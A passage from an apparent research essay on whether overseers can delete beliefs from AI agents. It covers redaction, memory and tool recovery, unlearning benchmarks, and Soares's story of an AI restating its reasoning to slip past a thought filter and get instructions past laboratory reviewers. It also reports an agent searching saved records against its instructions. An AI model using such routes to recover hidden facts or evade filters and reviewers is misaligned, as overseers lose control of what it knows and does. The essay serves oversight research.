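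Public information about a person that a model learned in training is part of its background knowledge, so these results are still valid for an overseer, but they apply less widely. Most of the people in these studies had published a good deal about themselves, often under their own names. A company's unannounced decision may have left no public trace, leaving the agent with only the clues in its files and its general knowledge. Lermen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

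### Whether more capable models infer more

Staab and colleagues found that larger models identified more of the attributes from unredacted text. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 identified 51%, the 70-billion-parameter version 66%, and GPT-4 85.5%.

Wen and Li report results for GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, on the same redacted text and with the same search tool.

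| Interview text | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | GPT-5.6 Terra, most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.0% | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| Names and entities masked | 26.6% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| Some details replaced with false ones | 15.4% | 34.3% | 46.2% |
| Identifying passages removed | 11.2% | 32.2% | 50.3% |

Terra, the newer model, did better than GPT-4.1 Mini on every version and lost a smaller share of its accuracy to redaction. When identifying passages were removed, GPT-4.1 Mini kept about 27% of its original accuracy, while Terra kept 37% without reasoning and 53% with the most reasoning.

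GPT-4.1 Mini was small even when it was new, so some of the gap may be due to size rather than generation. The two Terra columns come from the same weights, which shows that more reasoning helps even when background knowledge stays the same. But Terra also searched more successfully when it reasoned more, so these figures don't measure inference from the text alone.

Lermen and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, because they varied only the reasoning effort of the model that checked each proposed match, and that model had no search tool. On the LinkedIn task, high effort raised the share of accounts found at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%, but it made little difference at 90% precision (55.0% with low effort and 54.2% with high). On the film task, where the clues were sparser, high effort helped at both precision levels, raising the share from 5.2% to 8.5% at 90% precision. Extra reasoning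 seems to help most when the evidence is thin or the model has to be nearly certain.

Newer models may also be less likely to state what they infer. Krčo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as their attacker partly because GPT-5 often refused to guess people's attributes. When Wen and Li instructed the models to protect privacy, Terra at its highest reasoning setting named nobody, while the weaker Llama 4 Maverick named 47.6% of the interviewees correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also named nobody, but this was another case of suppression, since its searches had returned the interviewee's name in 62% of cases and it nearly always described the identifying evidence.

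### Redaction that works, and what it costs

Redaction works much better when the redactor knows which fact to protect. Krčo and colleagues tested a method in which a model repeatedly tries to infer a person's attributes and rewrites the text to block those inferences. Given the exact list of attributes to protect, the method reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 2% for plainly stated details and from 32% to 18% for implied ones. With a generic list from a popular redaction tool, the rates fell only to 56% and 26%. GPT-4.1 did both the rewriting and the final attack, so a stronger attacker might find clues it missed.

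An overseer who wants to delete a particular belief is in the better position, because they know what they are trying to hide.

Redacting the clues that allow inference also removes harmless information. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) measured both effects using 514 real emails and essays, with 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from them. They gave models a confidentiality policy, such as keeping business strategy secret, and had them redact each text. Another model then judged which statements a reader could still infer.

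| Method and model | Sensitive statements removed | Harmless statements kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking words, GPT-5 | 38.9% | 80.2% |
| One rewrite, GPT-5 | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| Two rewrites, GPT-5 | 77.1% | 45.6% |
| Two rewrites, Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.5% | 55.8% |
| Two rewrites, GPT-5 mini | 80.9% | 37.6% |

Even the most thorough method left about a fifth of the sensitive statements inferable, and it destroyed more than three-fifths of the harmless ones. These policies were often very broad, so removing a single belief should usually destroy fewer harmless statements. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, was a fairly weak model, and a stronger one might recover more of the removed information. The results may also overstate what could be inferred, since the emails may have been in the judge's training data, allowing it to supply facts that the redaction had removed.

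More capable models can help with redaction as well as with inference. Jeon and colleagues found that reasoning models generally removed more sensitive information when rewriting a text, and that repeated rewriting could partly make up for a weaker model. GPT-4.1 mini did slightly better after seven rewrites than GPT-5 did after two.

*Redakto* (2026) reports that its redaction is reliable across many kinds of text and in most cases barely affects the text's usefulness. *SurrogateShield* (2026) replaces personal details with invented ones instead of visible placeholders. In a trial with 100 queries, a model that tried to recover the original details found none of them, compared with 1.53% when the text had placeholders. The trial measured the recovery of hidden details, which is a narrower task than identifying a person from the rest of the text.

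Invented details can also lead an agent to give people false information. In Wen and Li's test, replacing identifying details with false ones changed under 1% of the characters and stopped every model on 44 of the 143 interviews. On some of the others, models noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and relied on the details that were still true. An overseer who used this method at Lyon might give the lease a false end date. That could keep the agent from inferring the closure, but the agent would then give the landlord the wrong date.

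## Getting the fact back from tools and from the model's weights

An agent needs almost no inference to recover a deleted fact if it can look the fact up again, or if its model learned the fact in training. In either case, the agent may still recover the fact after an overseer removes every clue from its files.

### The question that a deletion leaves open

Suppose the overseer deletes the sentence about the Lyon closure and all four items of paperwork. The agent still has to answer the supplier's email about whether to deliver chairs there in July. With the original sentence in memory, it would have had no reason to check the plant's calendar. Now it opens the calendar, as it might for any delivery, and finds no shifts after 30 June.

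The costs used earlier, €9,000 for a wasted delivery and €1,000 for a needless delay, show how strong the reason to look can be. An agent that can't check takes the cheaper risk, so if it gives the closure a probability $p$, its expected loss is

$$\min\big(9000\,p,\ 1000\,(1-p)\big).$$

If the calendar would settle the matter, this is also the most the agent should give up to consult it. The table applies the formula to the four independent clues from the earlier calculation, after the closure sentence has been removed.

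| Clues deleted | Probability of closure | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | €71 |
| One | 69% | €314 |
| Two | 27% | €733 |
| Three | 6% | €514 |
| All four | 1% | €90 |

Deleting two clues makes checking the calendar ten times as valuable, because an agent that was nearly sure is now in doubt. Even with all four clues deleted, the check is worth €90, far more than it costs.

A model can recall a deleted fact from its weights without looking anything up, as in the earlier case where a newspaper leaked the closure before the model's training ended. It can't recall a decision the company made after that training ended, so the risk is greatest for older facts that many people have written about.

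### How often agents reread what they have lost

The closest measurements come from coding agents whose software clears old text to save money. Agents reread files even when the earlier copy is still in the context. In *CORVUS* (2026), 834 of 3,207 file reads (26%) were duplicates of this kind. Agents reread files when the first copy was buried under later text, when the file had changed, or to check an edit.

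Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, measured how much more often agents reread files when tool outputs are cleared from their history. Their method drops outputs longer than 500 characters but keeps a short record of each call so the agent can repeat it. Agents reread files 10.90 times per task with the full history, and this method added 3.80 to 5.04 rereads. When a language model summarised the old text instead, the increase was only 2.35. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a model with a mostly correct summary assumes it has everything it needs. An overseer might therefore prompt fewer lookups by replacing a deleted passage with smooth text than by leaving an obvious gap.

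The average can hide large differences between runs. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) counted 61 rereads across nine runs of one coding task. Of these, 24 repeated something the agent had read before its software compacted the history. Three runs accounted for 55 of the 61 rereads, and four runs had none.

Mason (2026), in *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, reports rates that differ even more. Mason replayed recorded sessions and simulated about 1.4 million removals, and the agent later asked for the removed item after only 0.0254% of them. But the recorded agent had never lost the text, so it had little reason to ask. In live use, where the text was actually removed, one ordinary session had four file removals and one reread, of a plan the agent needed throughout. Another session, with 681 turns, had 680 removals and 659 repeat requests, because the agent was cycling through more files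 than the software would keep.

Mason's software replaced each removed file with a note that gave the file's name and advised rereading it if needed. When a fresh copy of the model resumed one session, it said, unprompted, that it would reread the missing files. An overseer who wanted a deletion to last would not leave such a note.

These studies all concern files that the agent could reopen by name, so they give no rate for repeated web searches. They also don't show how often an agent would find a fact like the Lyon closure, where it would first have to think of the right source. Most coding sessions may never lose text. According to *TraceLab* (2026), software compacted the history in only 9.7% of real sessions, but it did so an average of 3.7 times in each of those.

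### When weights and memory restore each other

A fact that an agent holds in both its memory and its weights can survive deletion from either one. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this backflow. If the overseer deletes the fact only from memory, the model can produce it from its weights in a later conversation, and the program can save that reply as a new memory. If developers remove it only from the weights, the program can retrieve it from memory and put it back into the context. While the model stays fixed, the fact can return only to the context, but it may also return to the weights if the developers later train the model on the agent's records.

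Wang and colleagues treat both places, which goes beyond editing text. Their method starts with the memory, so that the agent can't supply the fact again while the model is in training:

1. The program adds the forgotten records to a blocklist, which stops the agent from retrieving them.
2. It follows a record of what came from what and removes items derived from the forgotten records, a form of provenance closure.
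3. Developers train the model to answer the forgotten questions as a randomly initialised model would, while keeping its answers to other questions correct.

The third step minimises

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}}^{\text{retain}} + \lambda\, T^2\, L_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{forget}}.$$

The first term penalises wrong answers to retained questions. The second measures how far the model's word probabilities on forgotten questions are from those of the random model. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and the temperature $T$ smooths the probabilities. The aim is to make the model unsure about the forgotten questions, because training it to be confidently wrong tends to damage other knowledge.

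The second step is less clear. The formal rule deletes every derived item, but Wang and colleagues also describe keeping items that have other surviving sources. A summary kept for that reason could still contain the forgotten fact.

They tested the method on a medical model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results for 100 forgotten questions from medical licensing exams. The last column measures how well an attacker could tell from the model's behaviour which questions it had trained on, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

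| What the researchers changed | Forgotten questions correct | New test questions correct | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Cleaning only the memory left the agent able to answer most of the questions it was meant to forget. Changing the weights caused nearly all of the fall in accuracy. Adding the memory step lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points more, but it helped against the attacker.

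But exam questions are a poor test of whether a fact is gone. Before any forgetting, the model did slightly worse on the questions it was later made to forget than on new ones, which suggests that it answered both from general medical knowledge. A twin that had never seen the 100 questions would probably have got about 90% of them right. The treated agent scored 73%, which is below that estimate but still far too high to meet the absence standard.

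The experiments also don't measure how often backflow happens. In a test of the whole cycle of storing, querying and deleting, the rate at which the agent retrieved forgotten records fell from 100% to 0%. This shows that the blocklist works, but not that the model never writes the facts back. Wang and colleagues rely on a case study for the loop itself.

### Separating recall from retrieval

An overseer choosing a remedy has to know whether a deleted fact came back through retrieval or from the model's weights. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, test this by asking each question with the database intact, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and all retrieval switched off. A correct answer with retrieval off comes from the weights, while one that the model gives after the deletion but loses when retrieval is switched off depends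 on something it retrieved.

Raeesi and Roed studied a small model that its developers had trained to look facts up in a database instead of learning them. Across 12,228 deletions, each covering a fact and its known aliases, the model recalled the deleted answer from its weights only 0.11% of the time. With retrieval on, the rate of correct answers ranged from 0.7% with the developers' database to 13.6% with one that Raeesi and Roed filled with related entries.

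For example, they deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, but the model found another entry giving the city as the seat of the US government and answered correctly. This is close to re-derivation, since the second entry did not come from the first and the model needed only a trivial inference to use it.

The 13.6% is more serious than it looks, because the model answered only about 33% of the questions on that type of database correctly even with nothing deleted. After the deletions, it still gave about two-fifths as many correct answers as before. The study tested only single facts and one model with 382 million parameters, so it doesn't show what a stronger model could infer from several entries together.

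An overseer could run a similar check on the Lyon agent, first with memory and tools off, then with memory on, and finally with both on. If the agent reports the closure only in the last run, it needed a tool to find it.

### A benchmark with three channels

In October 2026, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, introduced the Agent Unlearning Benchmark. It covers three channels through which a fact can return: the model's weights, its persistent memory and its tool calls. Lin and colleagues define how recoverable a set of forgotten facts is for an agent $\mathcal A$ as

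$$\mathrm{Rec}_f(\mathcal A) = \sup_{c,\,\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[S_f(\tau_{\mathcal A}(x; c, \alpha))\big].$$

Here $x$ is a question about the forgotten facts, $c$ is a condition such as having memory or tools, and $\alpha$ is a permitted strategy for prompting the agent and using its tools. $\tau$ is the agent's full record of work on the question, and $S_f$ scores how much of the forgotten fact appears in it. The formula averages this score over the questions and takes the highest average across all conditions and permitted strategies. Forgetting succeeds if that value is below a set limit and the agent has lost little of its other ability.

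This is a version of the absence standard with a numerical threshold. Because it scores the whole record, it would catch an agent that found a fact with a tool and then didn't mention it. It applies only within declared limits on what the agent may access, so an overseer could meet the first requirement by cutting off the tools, which the second requirement is meant to penalise.

The experiments are much narrower than the definition. Lin and colleagues used 200 invented authors with 20 questions each, and trained two 8-billion-parameter models to forget ten of the authors, using three methods on each model. They scored only the final answers, by word overlap with a reference answer, and tested four conditions without searching for the best strategy. The table gives the average scores for the six resulting models and the scores for one of them, Qwen3 trained with KL minimisation.

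| What the agent could use | Average, forgotten authors | Average, retained authors | Qwen3 with KL, forgotten | Qwen3 with KL, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 29.7 | 34.9 | 16.8 | 19.1 |
| Weights and memory | 33.7 | 56.8 | 30.1 | 48.8 |
| Weights and search tool | 12.9 | 17.3 | 14.9 | 18.7 |
| All three | 20.6 | 39.8 | 36.9 | 63.0 |

The last two columns are a good reason to use a worst-case definition. This model had forgotten more than any other when judged by its weights alone, but with memory and tools it scored higher on the forgotten authors than any other complete agent.

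However, the search results do not measure whether agents reacquire forgotten facts. According to the caption of the paper's overview diagram, neither the memory nor the searchable profiles ever contained the forgotten authors, so the agents would have had nothing to find. But when Lin and colleagues explain how they built the data, they describe records for all 200 authors, which would include the ten forgotten ones.

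Even if the records were there, the search tests would show little. Access to the tool halved the average score on retained authors, so the agents were bad at using it. Tests of agents that can't look up permitted facts don't show whether they could look up forbidden ones. Qwen3 models with the search tool also returned empty answers to between 24.5% and 58% of the questions about forgotten authors. In the complete agent with the highest score on those authors, the model called the tool for only 0.5% of the questions, so the tool can't explain that score.

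One published example leaves it unclear what the stores held. When asked about a forgotten author, Raven Marais, the agent with search described another author's childhood, as it might if it found no record of Marais. The agent with memory correctly mentioned that Marais's mother was a zoologist, which the model without memory had left out. That detail might have come from a stored record, or the extra text might have prompted the model to recall it. The answer about the wrong author still scored 16.9, so a low score on this measure can come from shared wording alone.

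Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the poor results on retained authors limit what anyone can conclude about recovery through tools. A better test would confirm that the agent can find retained facts, put the forgotten facts in known documents, and compare the agent with an otherwise identical one that was never exposed to those facts. The benchmark's design includes this comparison, but the published results don't report it.

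### Restricting what the agent can reach

An overseer who deletes a belief could also block the sources that would restore it. In terms of cuts, blocking a source makes its contents removable. For example, blocking the company's published list of premises would make item N (the lack of a new site) removable again.

The software that runs the agent's tools can enforce this. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) describes a layer that checks each command before it runs and stops redundant ones, such as opening a file the agent has already read. An overseer could use a similar check to block requests for particular sources. Telling the agent not to look is less reliable. One of Saha's agents recovered facts from a deleted file by searching saved records of its session, although its instructions prohibited such commands.

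The overseer must also know which sources to block, and that list may be as incomplete as a list of ground sets. Filtering by topic isn't enough, because a request for Lyon's opening hours in July doesn't mention a closure. An agent blocked from one source may also recover the fact another way, as the fault-finding agent described earlier did when it worked out a process's name from other data after the name was removed from its lists.

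The larger problem is that the agent often needs the same sources for its work. The Lyon agent uses the calendar to book deliveries and repairs in June, and it can't do either if the overseer blocks the calendar. If the overseer hides only the entries after 30 June, the agent sees an empty July, which is what revealed the closure before. A notice that Lyon's July entries are restricted would also be a clue. Hiding July for every plant would avoid singling out Lyon, but the agent could no longer plan July deliveries for the other plants.

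Losing access to information can make a model perform worse. Raeesi and Roed cite an earlier test of the limited memory model in which switching off the whole database lowered its factual accuracy score by about 19 points. In a test by Mason, two of 18 sessions produced an empty reply after old tool results were removed, because the user's next message depended on a removed result. Blocking a few well-chosen sources should usually do less harm than these broad cuts.

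The company could reduce this drawback by having the agent pass every question about delivery dates, for any plant, to a person who is allowed to know about the closure. The agent would then have no reason to open the calendar when the supplier wrote, and passing on the question would reveal nothing about Lyon. But that person would have to spend time on every such email, including those about plants that are staying open. This works best when the sensitive decisions are few and easy to recognise, and badly when most of the agent's work involves them.

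Blocking tools doesn't affect what the model already knows. If the model learned about the closure in training, the overseer can use a possibly weaker model whose training ended before the leak, or have developers train the fact away, as Wang and colleagues tried to do. A model that keeps most facts in a database would make the problem easier, but it would still need enough general knowledge to do the job, and that knowledge may let it interpret an empty calendar.

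## Whether any deletion can hold against a capable reasoner

An agent can recover a deleted fact from its files, its tools or its weights. An overseer can block some of these routes, though doing so has drawbacks, and it may be futile against an agent that reasons well enough to find another. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a similar argument in two 2023 essays, *Truth and Advantage* and *Deep Deceptiveness*. He was writing about training an AI not to think certain thoughts, but most of his argument also applies to deleting beliefs.

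### Soares's argument

In *Truth and Advantage*, Soares imagines developers who want an AI not to notice that the Earth is round. While the AI is simple, they can feed it flat-earth tracts. Later it learns that shadows in Alexandria and Syene differ, and uses trigonometry to work out that the Earth is round and how large it is, as Eratosthenes did in the third century BC. The developers can't train the AI to avoid this reasoning, because it relies on trigonometry, an understanding of shadows and a map of Egypt, and an AI without such knowledge would be of little use. Watching for a growing suspicion that the Earth is round doesn't help either, because the AI may learn each piece for some other purpose and then combine them all at once.

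The argument has four premises:

1. The belief is true and helps the agent towards its goals.
2. The agent is good at finding useful truths and can reach them by many routes.
3. The overseer can't remove all the grounds for the belief without destroying the agent's competence.
4. A filter recognises the belief only under some descriptions.

If all four hold, the agent should eventually form the belief again, or form an equivalent one that it can use in the same way and that the filter misses.

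Soares illustrates the fourth premise with a story in *Deep Deceptiveness*. An AI designs experiments and sends instructions to a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it to drop any thought about deceiving people, including thoughts about the staff who review its instructions. The AI notices that long instructions bring long delays, and from the pattern it estimates a better than 1% chance that its next batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years. It tries to find out what causes the delays, but this trained filter keeps cutting its thoughts short. So it restates the problem as a search through an abstract network, a format in which the filter has never operated. Nothing in the search triggers the filter, and the AI finds that it should wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen small requests first, which would get the instructions past the reviewers.

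In Soares's story, which he calls fanciful, the staff sometimes reject long instructions, but the developers had kept those cases out of the AI's memory. Without these records, which would have shown that a rejection is harmless, the AI extrapolated from the remaining delays to a disaster. This gave it a strong reason to look for a way around the reviewers. Similarly, deleting the memo about a refit at Lyon made a closure seem more likely.

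The idea that truths are connected comes from an older essay, *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the same institute. He imagines someone lying to a geologist about which beach a pebble came from. The geologist may spot the lie at once from signs the liar has never heard of. People occasionally have to tell a second and a third lie to protect the first. In *Dark Side Epistemology*, Yudkowsky writes that after a single lie "the truth is ever after your enemy", and Soares repeats the line almost word for word.

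But an overseer who only deletes isn't lying, and Yudkowsky himself says silence carries less of this risk than an outright lie. If the overseer gives the Lyon lease a false end date, the agent could discover the contradiction in the landlord's next letter. Deleting the date avoids that contradiction, though the agent may still relearn the date from the letter.

### Facts that nothing else reveals

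A true and useful belief can have no grounds apart from the text that stated it. Suppose the Lyon agent's memory held a random 128-bit key to the payroll files. After the overseer deletes every copy and descendant, the agent can only guess among about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible keys. At a trillion guesses a second, it would need about $5 \times 10^{18}$ years on average. In the main tests of *AfterDeleteBench*, the never-exposed agents likewise recovered none of the invented codes.

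Yudkowsky accepts that many connections are too weak to use. He doubts that a pebble could reveal the Earth's countries or people, because other planets would produce the same pebble. The gravity of a penny on Earth accelerates the Moon by about $4.5 \times 10^{-31}$ metres per second squared, but nobody could tell from the Moon whether the penny landed heads or tails, because heat and quantum effects would swamp the difference.

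An agent can sometimes recover a deleted fact even if the fact is arbitrary. A four-digit door code may be as random as the key, but an agent that can test codes at the lock needs at most 10,000 attempts to find it. People also link secrets to other information when they choose or use them. A locksmith's invoice might quote the door code, or someone might have chosen it because it was their daughter's birthday.

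A deletion may also last longer in practice when nothing in the agent's work depends on the deleted belief, because an agent doesn't pursue every inference open to it. If the Lyon agent only corrected spelling in newsletters, it might hold all four items of paperwork for years without connecting them, though that would not satisfy the absence standard.

None of this weakens Soares's argument in the case he most wants it to cover. In his story, the AI's plan works because of how laboratories and reviewers behave. Facts of that kind have many connections to other facts, and an agent with a deadline has good reason to look for them.

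### How much a good reasoner can infer

Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Alien Message*, describes an extreme case of inference from little evidence. He imagines a human civilisation with one potential Einstein in every thousand people. The stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second, and after about seven weeks they have sent a grid of 4,194,304 bits. Further grids arrive every ten years. After three of them, physicists have worked out that the grids are pictures of objects in a universe with five dimensions of space, and they have good equations for how the objects move.

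Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the leading one.

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal replied in 2023 that the first few frames would rule out a great many possible worlds, but the 21st would add almost nothing to the first 20. A film of two apples falling side by side seems to count against the idea that masses attract each other, since both accelerate downwards and neither moves towards the other. The apples do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times more force. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind to measure such an attraction.

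Near the start of the reply, titotal invites readers to study a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and to think how an AI might derive relativity from them. titotal later reveals that both are computer graphics, made by software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. An AI that confidently deduced either theory from them would have been wrong about the world that produced the pictures.

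Yudkowsky and titotal are partly addressing different questions. Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity, while titotal argues against giving it a fairly high probability. For an overseer, the probability an agent assigns to a hypothesis matters much more than whether the agent considers it. Any competent agent can consider that a plant might close, and in the earlier calculation an agent with none of the Lyon clues already gave this a probability of 1%. The deletion fails only when evidence raises that probability enough to change what the agent does.

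Soares's own example shows how much depends on which evidence is available. Eratosthenes found the Sun directly overhead at Syene when it was about 7.2 degrees from overhead at Alexandria, roughly 5,000 stadia to the north. If the Sun is very far away, the Earth must be curved, with a circumference of 250,000 stadia. But the same two shadows also fit a flat Earth with a Sun about 39,600 stadia up:

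$$\frac{5000}{\tan 7.2^\circ} \approx 39{,}600.$$

Even a very capable reasoner can't tell from the first two shadows whether the Earth is round or flat. Measuring a third shadow far enough away would distinguish the two. At 20,000 stadia north of Syene, the angle would be 28.8 degrees on a round Earth and about 26.8 degrees on a flat one.

Yudkowsky notes that one more bit of evidence can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that it conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Identifying one employee among 1,000 equally likely candidates takes about ten bits. If the retained text carries only three bits about the employee's identity, even an ideal reader will usually be left with many candidates.

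Limited computation can also stop an agent from recovering a deleted belief. Suppose the overseer deletes two secret prime numbers, each about 300 digits long, but leaves their product in the agent's files. The product implies both primes, so it is a ground set by itself, in the terms used earlier. But no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer find the primes in a practical time, so the deletion should hold even though the grounds remain. This protection depends on the unproved assumption that no fast method exists, and a large quantum computer would defeat it. Few of the beliefs that overseers want to delete are protected in this way. The Lyon closure, for example, can be inferred in a few lines of reasoning.

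Both limits are weaker for an agent that can gather more evidence. As titotal points out, a real AI would not be confined to two or three pictures. The flat-Earth AI could ask someone in a third city to measure a shadow, just as the Lyon agent can open the plant's calendar. The second premise is therefore strongest for agents that choose their own observations, which are also the agents people find most useful.

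### Narrow tasks

Whether an overseer can remove all the grounds for a deleted belief depends on the agent's task. Soares complains that people who hope to keep an AI from using the roundness of the Earth often then propose having it put satellites into geosynchronous orbit. No agent could do that job without the forbidden fact. The same problem arises at Lyon if the company asks one agent to plan the closure without knowing about it.

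But many jobs need only one of the four items. An agent that answers the landlord needs the lease (L), and one that arranges transfers needs the staffing decision (M). The company could keep all its records in use and divide the work so that no agent has more than one of the items. In the earlier calculation with independent clues, any single clue left the probability of closure at 6%, below the 10% at which an agent would hold the delivery.

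This works only while the files stay separate. If the transfers agent tells the landlord's agent that the Lyon staff are leaving in June, the landlord's agent has two clues and reaches 27%. The company also can no longer do any task that requires one agent to have two of the items, such as checking that the staff leave before the lease ends. The lease alone still shows that nobody will be at the old address in July.

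A short task also gives an agent fewer chances to come across a belief, since it might run for ten steps instead of 1,000. An overseer could start a fresh copy for each email, with only the documents that the email requires. The third premise is therefore false for much clerical work. It looks much more plausible for the kind of work Soares had in mind, a long research project where nobody knows in advance which facts the agent will need.

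### One belief under many descriptions

The earlier experiments with paraphrases showed that filters miss reworded beliefs. Soares makes the stronger claim that an agent looking for a way to reach its goal will tend to find the descriptions its filter misses. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* (2023), a reply to Soares, supports this claim with an experiment that involved no thinking.

In 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test and resume afterwards. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to speed up at random, so that some of them passed. The organisms evaded the test without having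 any deceptive thoughts that a filter could have found.

The experiment supports Soares's argument only when something selects for evasion. Ofria's organisms changed over many generations because the evaders left more descendants. When an overseer deletes text from an agent with fixed weights, nothing selects for the wordings that get through. Selection begins if developers later train the model on its successful runs. It may also begin if the agent keeps notes on which approaches worked, since it can then repeat a plan that passed the filter without knowing why it did.

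Ofria solved his problem by having the program measure replication in the main environment and automatically remove any organism that outpaced its ancestors, which left no separate environment in which the organisms could behave differently. The equivalent at Lyon is to check the agent's emails instead of its thoughts. A second model that knows about the closure could read each draft and judge whether a supplier would learn of it. Judging a finished email should be easier than recognising every thought that might lead to one, although emails can also reveal the closure in many ways. For example, "Please send the chairs to Lille" does so without mentioning dates or buildings.

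Readers of *Deep Deceptiveness* also suggested a better filter. One proposed that the system should rate each plan, marking it down if it is deceptive or would get the results of deception by some other route. The system could restate each plan in several ways before judging it. Others replied that the search that leads an AI to facts about biology also leads it to facts about its reviewers. A filter broad enough to block the facts about reviewers might also block many of the facts about biology. A filter that could separate them would need the AI's full reasoning ability, reliably directed at a goal the developers had chosen, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

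This objection is weaker when the overseer wants to delete one known belief. The overseer can give the filter the deleted sentence and the agent's files, and have it check whether the agent's latest step implies the sentence. Checking an inference is often easier than finding it. But the filter would still have to follow whatever notation the agent had switched to, so it would need to be roughly as capable as the agent.

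### An agent that endorses not knowing

Another commenter thought Soares's story was unfair to the developers because its AI uses all its intelligence to get the experiments done and none to stay honest. If the AI also wanted to be honest, and endorsed that wish on reflection, the commenter argued, it would look for ways its own plans might mislead people and fix them, so its intelligence would strengthen the filter.

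The main reply was that training is unlikely to make an AI want to be honest. Developers would begin by penalising simple signs of deception, which would give the AI a set of reflexes. Once the AI can examine those reflexes, it may treat them as obstacles to its goal instead of adopting honesty as a goal. The laboratory work gives it a concrete target, but nobody has precisely defined the vast range of behaviour that "avoid deception" covers.

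The first commenter answered that two competing goals can remain in balance, and gave the example of an agent that maximises

$$\log A + \log B,$$

where $A$ could stand for progress on the experiments and $B$ for honesty. The logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero, so the agent never gives up either goal entirely. If it divides a fixed amount of effort between them, it splits the effort equally. This shows that a stable combination is possible. The commenter agreed that nobody yet has a reliable way to train one, and that penalties might teach an AI only to avoid getting caught.

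An agent that agrees to stay ignorant of a particular fact faces a further difficulty. It has to recognise the thought that Lyon is closing in order to steer away from it, but a rule that names the thought reveals it. A rule can instead identify the question to avoid without giving the answer, as in blinded medical trials, where researchers agree not to find out which patients received the drug. A company could likewise tell its agent not to work out what will happen at *any* plant after June. This rule doesn't single out Lyon, and an agent that accepted it would stop when it noticed that the lease and the transfers were leading it to a conclusion about a plant's future.

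The agent would still have all the grounds for the deleted belief, so the deletion would hold only if the agent followed the rule. Earlier results are mixed. When Wen and Li told one strong model to protect privacy, it named nobody, although it could identify most of the people. But one of Saha's coding agents searched saved records against its instructions.

### The arithmetic of repeated filtering

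Even a good filter can fail if the agent runs for long enough. Suppose that at each step the agent re-derives the belief with probability $r = 0.05$, and that the filter catches it with probability $c = 0.95$. The belief then gets through at a given step with probability $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$. If the steps are independent, the probability that it gets through at least once in $n$ steps is

$$1 - \big(1 - r(1-c)\big)^n = 1 - 0.9975^n.$$

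That is about 22% for 100 steps and 92% for 1,000. The risk passes one half at step 277.

| Share of re-derivations the filter catches | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5% | 22% | 92% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

To keep the risk over 1,000 steps at 1%, the filter would have to catch about 99.98% of re-derivations. Making the belief harder to infer lowers the risk just as effectively. If a partial cut reduced $r$ from 0.05 to 0.005, the 95% filter would be about as likely to let the belief through in 1,000 steps as it now is in 100.

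The rates are only illustrative, and a real agent's steps are unlikely to be independent. Dependence can make the result much better or much worse.

Suppose the filter always misses 5% of wordings and always catches the rest, and each agent keeps to one wording. Then 95% of agents never get the belief past the filter, however long they run, and the other 5% do so the first time they re-derive it. The risk is about 5% at both 100 and 1,000 steps, instead of 92% at 1,000. But if the overseer runs 1,000 agents with different wordings, about 50 will get the belief past the filter, and checking their text again with the same filter won't catch them.

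Now suppose that the filter misses at random, but the agent tries again after each deletion. The grounds are still in its context, so this is the more natural assumption, and the resilience experiments found that some thoughts did return several times. If a deleted belief comes back within the same step with probability 0.8, the chance $s$ that it eventually gets past the filter in that step, once it has appeared, satisfies

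$$s = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.8 \times s,$$

which gives $s \approx 0.21$, four times the original 0.05. The risk over 100 steps rises from 22% to 65%.

| Assumption | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 22% | 92% |
| Each agent keeps to one wording | 5% | 5% |
| A deleted belief returns 80% of the time in the same step | 65% | Over 99.9% |

An overseer could measure these dependencies by testing many copies of an agent and counting how many runs fail, instead of multiplying an average error rate. One run with ten failures and nine runs with none would give the same average as ten runs with one failure each, but the two cases would call for different remedies.

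The formula also treats one escape as a complete failure. An unwanted belief may pass the filter and have no effect, or the filter may remove it at the next step before the agent acts. But if the agent writes the belief to memory, it doesn't need to infer it again. A second check on outgoing actions would lower the risk most if its mistakes had different causes from the first filter's. Two filters that run on the same model may well miss the same sentences.

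### Which beliefs should stay deleted

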